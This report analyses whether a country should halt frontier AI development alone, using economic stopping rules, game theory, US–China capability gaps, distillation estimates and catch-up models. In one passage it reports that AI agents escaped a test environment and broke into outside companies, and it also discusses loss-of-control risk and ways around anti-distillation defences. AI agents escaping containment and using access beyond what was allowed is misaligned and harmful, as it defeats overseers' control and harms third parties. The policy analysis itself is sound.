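# Stopping AI development in one country while others continue

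## One society's decision to stop, and what foreign developers change

A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day. Many researchers, including some at those companies, fear that more capable systems could lead to a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control, that would harm every country no matter who caused it. A country that shares this fear can halt the work on its own territory but not abroad. The practical question in 2026 is whether giving up this work is pointless if foreign developers continue.

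By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories accept that competitive pressure keeps any single laboratory from slowing down. American laboratories and policymakers similarly worry that a slowdown in the United States could hand the lead to China.

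A stop, or pause, is a halt to work that makes AI systems more capable. Safety research and the use of existing systems may continue. A stop is unilateral if one country halts while others remain free to continue, and joint if two or more countries halt, each on condition that the others do. A stopping rule sets out when a society halts development and when it resumes. Pacing means developing more slowly than one could, without halting. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models several pacing rules proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One reserves 70% of a laboratory's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) for customers and 25% for published safety research. Another allows each company to create at most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month.

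### The decision for a society alone

Suppose for the moment that only one society can build advanced AI. A stop then pays if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × what is at stake > cost of delay.

The stake is everything the society would lose in a catastrophe. The harms of delay include slower growth, later medicines and the deaths that those medicines would have prevented. Another month of waiting is worthwhile as long as that month's reduction in risk, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the harm from that month's delay.

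Gan separates the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, which builds up with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. A stop removes the training danger only until training resumes, and the danger from existing systems continues throughout. If nobody learns anything during the stop, it postpones the training danger and adds months of exposure to existing systems. The lasting gain comes from safety knowledge, which makes every later system less dangerous. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the left side of the inequality rests on judgement.

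Two economic treatments show how a society might pick its dates. Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when rapid AI progress should stop. In the simplest model of the working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a society runs advanced AI for some number of years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and every year carries a probability δ that humanity dies out. One more year of AI adds growth of g. It also costs δ times the value of a year of life, which Jones writes as v(c), the number of years' consumption that a person with consumption c would give for it. The society should go on until

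v(c) = g/δ.

Population and the discount rate don't affect the decision, because they scale the gain and the loss equally. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v(c), the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. The society then continues AI development until its people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

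How long v(c) takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over the period. Economists often prefer a more sharply curved function, in which wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, v(c) reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so the society stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% risk of extinction over that time. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ drops to 5, which is below the starting v(c) of 6, and the society should stop at once with either function.

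Jones admits that he made up the 1% and the 2%, but the model's sensitivity to them is useful. Doubling the risk changes the optimal choice from forty years of AI to none, and experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two. A second version of his model treats the extinction risk as a single gamble. With the same curved utility, society should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth, and only 7.1% in exchange for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives offset lost lives directly and don't depend on the falling value of extra consumption.

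Jones himself says that his model leaves out the main reason for a temporary stop, which is that waiting might make AI safer. Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds decisions about pausing. A correction to its code in August 2025 revealed cases in which some pause is better than none.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on safety progress. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, who have on average about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would permanently cut mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below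 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

A society that can wait has a more interesting problem. Each year of delay lowers the risk of a disastrous launch, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ for the rate after success (1/1,400) and r for the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, rearranged, gives a rule for resuming: launch when the remaining probability of catastrophe has fallen to

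(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the starting risk is 20% and safety work removes half of the remaining risk every year, r is 0.69, the threshold is about 3.4%, and the best delay is a little over two and a half years. If safety work removes 90% a year, the best delay is fifteen months. At 10% a year it is eight months, and at 1% it is zero, because people would die waiting while the risk barely fell. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work advances at a moderate pace.

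Bostrom also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the dangerous system itself to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop quickly up to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

The two analyses are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, since Jones gives a condition for halting and Bostrom gives one for resuming. They tolerate different levels of risk mostly because of how they treat longer lives, and Jones's figures move much closer to Bostrom's when he assumes that AI reduces mortality. The other major difference is whose lives they count. When Jones leaves out gains in life expectancy, the acceptable risk approaches zero as he gives future generations more weight. Bostrom leaves future generations out, and in a forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warned that an overall judgement would have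 to include other important factors. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom is more guarded, denying that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy.

### What foreign developers change

Both calculations assume one decision for the whole world. In reality several governments decide, and they can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Jones observes that poorer people should accept larger gambles for growth, because extra consumption matters more to them. Suppose two countries agree that AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, and both have the sharply curved utility. One has American levels of consumption and the other has half that. In Jones's formula, the richer country's v(c) is 6, above the critical 5, so it should stop at once. The poorer country's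 v(c) is 2.5, so it should continue for more than five years and accept a total extinction risk of about 10%, though a catastrophe would kill the people of the richer country too.

Foreign developers alter the richer country's decision in three ways. The most obvious is that its stop reduces only the danger from its own laboratories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) invokes the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a dangerous step and the least cautious one settles the outcome for all. How much risk remains depends on who else is working on frontier systems. If foreign developers cannot reach dangerous capabilities without the leader's discoveries, the leader's stop removes most of the danger for as long as it holds. If they are close behind and careless, the stop may do little to reduce the danger,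 which would then come from a foreign laboratory.

Stopping also gives a country's rivals time to take the lead in AI, which can bring income, military security and influence over the rules that others follow. Views differ enormously on how much a lead is worth. Some writers believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all others. Rendall and colleagues also report the opposite view, that espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. People who argue for racing tend to overlook that a lead has value only in futures without a catastrophe, so a government that thinks disaster likely should care less about who is ahead.

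Finally, stopping may change what other countries do. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if it believed that the United States was. If so, visible American restraint would remove a reason for China to hurry. A country that solves a safety problem also has good reason to share the solution, because no state wants a rival to lose control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause could intensify the competition by drawing attention to the strategic importance of AI, and that development could move to less cooperative states.

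With these changes the condition for a stop becomes

fall in worldwide probability × stake > cost of delay + chance of losing position × value of position.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause a society a loss of 100, in whatever unit it uses to measure losses. Stopping AI development for a year cuts the probability of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by 8, but the delay causes a loss of 3. If there are no foreign developers, stopping leaves the society better off by 5.

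If rivals continue, the same stop cuts worldwide risk by only 4 points, a benefit worth 4. The society still loses 3 from the delay, and a 10% chance of losing a position worth 30 adds an expected loss of 3. The losses total 6, so stopping leaves the society 2 worse off.

If the rivals stop as well, the cut returns to 8 points and the society's position is safe. Each side has to check that the other has stopped. If this monitoring reduces the benefit by 1, the society still gains 4 overall, so stopping is worthwhile again.

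All three answers depend on the assumptions behind them. If the chance of losing the position were 3% instead of 10%, stopping alone would be narrowly worthwhile even if the rivals continued. The answer also changes if the rivals might join once the society stops. The society would then gain 4 if they joined and lose 2 if they continued, so stopping first would be worthwhile if the chance of their joining were above one in three.

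### Two games

When each country's best choice depends on what the other does, the problem is one of game theory. A country's payoff is how well it does, by its own standards, under a given combination of choices. Its best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other country does. An equilibrium is a combination in which each country is playing its best response, so neither would gain by changing its choice alone, though the outcome can still be bad for both.

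The invented example can be extended to two identical countries, A and B, that each get 0 if both continue. As before, A gets 4 if both stop and −2 if it stops alone. If only B stops, A gets 7, because it gains 4 from the safety that B's stop provides, loses nothing from delay, and has a 10% chance of taking over a position worth 30. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. If penalties, perhaps lost trade, reduce the payoff from continuing alone by 5, to 2, the game becomes a coordination game called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but can each catch a hare alone.

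| Choices | A's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 | 4 |
| A continues, B stops | 7 | 2 |
| A stops, B continues | −2 | −2 |
| Both continue | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever B does, A does better by continuing. A gets 7 instead of 4 if B stops, and 0 instead of −2 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 0, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both stopped. A promise to stop does not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

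In the stag hunt, A's best response is to copy B. If B stops, A gets 4 by stopping and 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −2 by stopping and 0 by continuing. Both stopping and both continuing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these payoffs, each country stops only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to stop. Reassurance therefore matters in the stag hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, and two countries that both want to stop may still race because they distrust each other.

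Axios calls the situation of the laboratories and the countries a classic prisoner's dilemma, but that depends on the payoffs and could be wrong. If the stake in the example is doubled to 200 and everything else in the original version stays the same, stopping becomes a country's best response whatever the other does. If the other country continues, stopping yields 2 and continuing yields 0. If the other country stops, stopping yields 12 and continuing yields 11. So whether governments face a dilemma depends in part on how bad and how likely they think the catastrophe would be. Formal models of AI races vary the same quantities in more detail.

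Monitoring can also change countries' incentives. In a second model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a joint pause benefits both countries but leaves each with an incentive to advance in secret. Enough monitoring removes that incentive and lets cooperation hold. Even then, racing by both countries remains an equilibrium, so they may never enter an agreement that would work once both had joined.

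### Firms and countries

Much of the public argument concerns companies, and only part of it applies to countries. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how each company can slow its own pace but not the others', so one that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. The same is true of countries. The paper also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much companies in democracies can slow down.

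A stop by one company addresses less of the world's risk than a national stop, because the company's domestic competitors continue as well as its foreign ones. The company loses customers and revenue, and may still have bills to pay. *Who Can Say No?* quotes an estimate from The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. The country may lose very little if the company's customers and engineers move to a domestic competitor. If the whole country stops, the business goes abroad, and the government has to consider security as well as lost income.

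Axios reports that OpenAI paused training of its models in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. Bostrom regards a pause by the leading developer as relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But this also limits the pause, since he puts the current lead at a few months and says it is unclear who holds it. A government moratorium can last longer, but it can also outlast its purpose, or exempt national security and so push the work into military programmes with less outside scrutiny.

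The largest difference between a stop within one country and a stop between countries is enforcement. If American AI companies would each stop as long as the others did, they can ask their government for a law that binds them all on the same day, which would end the dilemma among them. No authority can bind the United States and China in this way, so a joint stop between them lasts only as long as each government finds it worth keeping.

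## How far foreign developers trail and how much they take from the leader

The risk to a country that stops developing AI depends on how far behind its rivals are and how much of their progress comes from its work. Nearly all published estimates compare the United States with China.

### The measured gap

Evaluators measure a lead by counting the months between the date an American model first reached a given test score and the date a Chinese model matched it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this comparison with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies built every model that led the index, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

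Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own or their partners' servers. Since January 2026, the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. In another edition of the comparison, the lag was three months, or 7 points. Neither result measures the gap between the United States and China, because American companies also release open models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the four-month lag suggests that China trailed by less in 2026 than it has on average since 2023.

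All these figures have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 a score of 145.3, with a range from 141.9 to 148.4. If 8 points correspond to four months, that range equals more than three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. According to NDTV, it found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests combined single tasks, such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, with longer attacks that the model had to carry out on its own, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*.

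Results for a single model can differ just as much. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, and scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that it came out only 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. But a joint American and British government assessment, cited by Chris McGuire in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Developers choose which results they advertise, and the blogger gleech suggests that Chinese models may also cope less well with tasks unlike those in their training data, in which case the usual benchmarks overstate their abilities.

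Other recent estimates of the lag range from three to around eight months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half across dozens of tests. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Chinese and open-weight models trail by around eight months. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind over the past year, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up.

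### Models held back from release

Most of these comparisons use release dates, which can understate a lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in October and releases it in November. The releases are seven months apart, but the Chinese company reached that level nine months after the American one.

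The ChinaTalk article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would raise Epoch's figure from seven months to nine. The two months are the writer's guess, since outsiders seldom know when a company finished a model.

Restricted releases make the lag even harder to measure. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, according to the company's *2028* (2026). Fist and colleagues expect Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model of that level widely by the end of 2026, about eight months later.

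### What the follower takes from the leader

A follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means using what the leader has already discovered or released. The most discussed form of diffusion is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Using the leader's finished model saves the follower much expensive trial and error. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model tries hard problems many times and learns from its successes. A follower can instead ask the finished model for worked solutions and train its own model to imitate them. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one,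 and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The stronger model can also filter errors out of training data or grade the answers of the model in training, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, has limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models distilled from it. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and a developer that distils probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

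Followers copy methods as well as outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Once competitors know that something works, they know where to look, even when the leader publishes few details. But a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, as Epoch AI notes, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

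Waiting also makes some inputs cheaper. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring). According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers some months later, at a much lower price. Ideas spread through conversations, blog posts and researchers who change employers. They flow in both directions, so they help the follower less than they might seem to. Theft is more one-sided. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would give the follower the finished system at once.

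Chinese laboratories also depend on American chips, which they smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres. According to CFR, the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chips are best counted separately from diffusion, because halting American AI development would not by itself cut off their supply.

### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

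In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms by generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns the same month. MiniMax was responsible for roughly 13 million of the exchanges. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

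The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That is far more than the about 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI notes can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

The later figures are larger. Anthropic told two senators in a June letter that actors linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, most of them aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. The June and September totals may overlap, and better detection could explain part of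 the increase.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation. It wants Congress to act against them because existing export controls do not cover large-scale distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and treats the accusations as political. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

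Some of the best evidence that distillation matters comes from China. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as reasoning that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, has also said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

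### From compute to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, used compute to estimate how many months of progress Chinese laboratories gain from distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, mainly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured gap. ChinaTalk sets out the steps of the calculation.

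The conversion from compute to months carries most of the weight. Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP in effect treats each doubling of compute as worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute).

This implies that the frontier advances as if developers had 13 times more compute every year. They don't buy chips at that rate, so the figure makes sense only as what Epoch AI calls effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency. For example, four times the hardware and three times the efficiency would give a twelvefold increase.

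Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's rate implies 11 months. By the blog's figures, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of 14 to 29 months, so diffusion or something else would have to explain why the actual lead is 8 to 22 months shorter.

The ratio also depends on whose chips one counts. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five. In the project's scenario, China pools its chips in one national effort while American companies stay separate, so the top American company has at most twice as much compute as China. A study that Anthropic cites puts the ratio at about 11 if Washington tightens its restrictions. These ratios produce very different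 leads under IFP's formula.

| Compute compared | Ratio | Expected lead without diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Top American company and a pooled Chinese project | 2 | 3 months |
| All advanced chips in each country, 2024 | 5 | 7.5 months |
| United States and China's AI sector, after tighter restrictions | 11 | 11 months |
| Top laboratories in each country (IFP) | 16 | 13 months |

With a ratio of five, the expected lead is already close to the measured one, so distillation isn't needed to explain a difference between them. IFP's ratio is the better guide to today's models because individual companies train them. But if American companies use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, their advantage in research is smaller than 16 to one.

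If automated research speeds up progress at the frontier, each doubling of compute is worth fewer months, so the same 16-fold advantage gives a shorter lead. The formula also assumes that a software improvement helps small and large developers equally. Some improvements help more at larger scale, which would favour the Americans. Epoch AI argues this is true of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

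The 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation are half of the 13 months, or two of the four doublings in compute, so IFP is claiming that distillation helps Chinese laboratories as much as quadrupling their compute would. Epoch AI looked at the same R1 experiments and several other cases, and similarly concluded that distillation is probably worth several times more compute, but not ten times. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft made a similar estimate in months, that the gap could almost double without distillation. The ChinaTalk article suggests that diffusion as a whole is probably worth more than 6.5 months, since IFP counted only one channel.

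Nobody has directly measured how much distillation improves Chinese models. CNAS explains that a proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparisons of finished models are ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, which may be because their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to copy, or because they put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

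### Home-grown efficiency

The main alternative explanation for Chinese progress is that Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan argued that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain that progress. American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as genuine. A standard example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which makes models cheaper to run. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A shortage of chips also gives a laboratory good reason to try risky ideas that might save compute.

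Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains help Chinese laboratories catch up only if they come faster than American ones. If both sides adopt the same technique, a laboratory with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Most spending on compute goes on experiments, so a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas. American companies also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and they can copy the work that Chinese laboratories publish, which is much of what those laboratories do. The AI Futures Project says that DeepSeek's R1 probably cost closer to $1.6 billion than the advertised $6 million, and that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of chips just before American restrictions took effect.

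By IFP's arithmetic, if distillation contributed nothing, Chinese laboratories would have to be four times as efficient as American ones to be only 6.5 months behind. That seems unlikely when both sides read the same papers. A twofold advantage is more plausible, and it would account for about half of the 6.5 months that IFP credits to distillation. IFP's estimate could therefore be several months too high, even if large-scale distillation is real and useful.

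### The crackdown on distillation

In the autumn of 2026, American companies began making distillation much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and check any reasoning users send back to the model. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. It says these measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90–99%, and that it might give up 5–7% of its revenue as a result. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

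Both companies evaluated their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning helps least in programming, because a user still sees which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese laboratory can run the code to check whether the result is worth copying.

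If IFP is right, an effective block should eventually widen the gap from about 6.5 months towards 13. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could reach nine months, and cites a report from The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with hidden reasoning. But the American government was closing loopholes in chip rental at the same time, and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Either the block or tighter access to chips could therefore explain a wider gap in the coming months.

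The effect will also differ between companies. Interconnected argues that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from sister businesses and would lose less. Some Chinese researchers already doubt that they should rely on American models, and the Hindustan Times warns that American laboratories may regret shutting them out. A laboratory that can no longer copy has to build its own data and training methods, so its progress would depend less on whether the Americans continue.

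## How long a country that stops keeps its lead

When a leading country halts AI development, a follower that copies it has less and less to copy. The follower's catch-up time, the number of months it needs to reach the halted leader, is therefore longer than the lead. A country six months ahead could pause for more than six months before such a follower caught up. Catch-up time equals the lead only if the follower makes all its progress by itself. Dario Amodei reasons roughly as if the two were equal in an essay that Qian quotes, where he says that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

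### From the lead to the catch-up time

Gan works out how much longer in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model places both countries on one scale of capability. The follower advances by its own research at speed a, and diffusion closes a share d of the gap G each month:

follower's speed = a + dG.

If the follower keeps pace with the leader until the halt, the lead in months is G/(a + dG), the gap divided by the speed at which both countries move.

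After the halt the gap shrinks at the speed a + dG, which itself falls as the gap closes. Mathematically, the sum G + a/d decays at the constant rate d, and the follower draws level when only a/d remains. That takes

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG/a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

For example, if the gap is 100 units and the lead is six months, both countries move at 16.7 units a month before the halt. If u is about 3.9, the follower gets 13.3 of those units from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. After the halt, it covers 15.6 units in the first month but only 3.6 in the twelfth, when it catches up. It closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. A follower that made the same progress without diffusion would keep moving at 16.7 units a month and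 catch up in six months.

The ratio of catch-up time to lead depends only on how much of the follower's progress came from diffusion before the halt.

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Catch-up time with a 4-month lead | With a 6-month lead | With an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
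| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

Amodei's rule corresponds to the top row. The rule is roughly right unless diffusion is large, since even at 50% a six-month lead lasts only a little over eight months. For a given lead, a halted leader has least to fear from the follower that copies most, although copying is also what kept the lead short before the halt.

### What the 12 months rest on

The 12-month catch-up time in Gan's model is an input. Gan took it, along with a lead of four to eight months, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for both figures to be right. The share is 94% for a lead of four months, 80% for six and 58% for eight. Nobody has measured the actual share.

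The full model adds acceleration and covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate coding to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to do this. That figure also comes from the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about the speed of this period and offers the number "for the sake of example". In the model, compute doubles every six months, research speeds up with the square root of the compute used, and better models make the same compute up to ten times as productive. When the full model is fitted to these inputs and a six-month lead, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, close to the simple formula's result.

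Gan's calibration implies a larger compute gap than the estimates in the previous section. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute, a ratio of about 58 to one. IFP puts the ratio for the top laboratories at 16 to one, and the other ways of counting give lower ratios. A follower with more compute relies less on diffusion to keep pace, so it slows down less when the leader halts.

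Gan reports catch-up times for followers of several strengths, all six months behind. The table below matches these times to the compute ratios, assuming both countries put the same share of their compute into research. The times for ratios of 16 and 5 are interpolations between Gan's results.

| Leader's compute divided by follower's | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
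|---|---|---|
| 58 (Gan's calibration) | 0.13 | 12 months |
| 16 (top laboratories) | 0.25 | about 9½ months |
| 5 (all advanced chips in each country, 2024) | 0.45 | about 7½ months |
| 2 (top American company and a pooled Chinese project) | 0.71 | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 months |

The last figure is below six months because compute keeps growing. A follower with as much compute as the leader makes the leader's last six months of progress using more chips than the leader had at the time.

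ChinaTalk's work suggests a similar range. It estimates that Chinese laboratories would need 13 or 14 months to reach today's American level using only their own resources. They would probably need less, because they have already covered part of that distance and could keep copying released American work. But they would need more than their present lag of six or seven months, because they would run out of new American work to copy. For today's companies, nine or ten months is a better guess than 12. If the Chinese government pooled the country's chips, the catch-up time could fall to about the length of the American lead.

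### Slowing down without halting

Most safety rules that legislatures have considered would shorten a country's lead far less than a halt would. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that testing a new model for catastrophic abilities might cost a company $25 million, against a predicted $25–75 billion to train GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told the blog's author that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total cost of the rules then under discussion to about 1% of training costs. The author added another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chip tracking. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to a 9.8-fold one. The blog equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

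According to IFP figures cited in the blog, selling China advanced chips would reduce the same advantage to about twofold, which by this conversion would shorten the lead by at least eight months. The blog concedes that much stricter safety rules could one day slow American AI substantially. It presents rules on the use of AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as a greater concern because they burden the schools, hospitals and small businesses that have to adopt AI, and China is strongest at putting it to use.

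Pacing proposals go much further. In Gan's simple model, a leader that moves at speed v ends up with a gap of

(v − a)/d.

If v is at least the follower's own research speed, the follower never overtakes the leader. In the example above, that speed is 3.4 units a month, a fifth of the leader's full speed. A leader that moves more slowly eventually falls behind if both countries continue.

A leading country that slows down can stay ahead, but its lead shrinks, so it can't pause for as long later. If the leader in the example drops to half speed, the gap falls from 100 units to 50 within a year. The leader could then halt for about eight months before the follower caught up, instead of 12. Over a longer period the gap settles at 37 units, which allows a halt of just under seven months.

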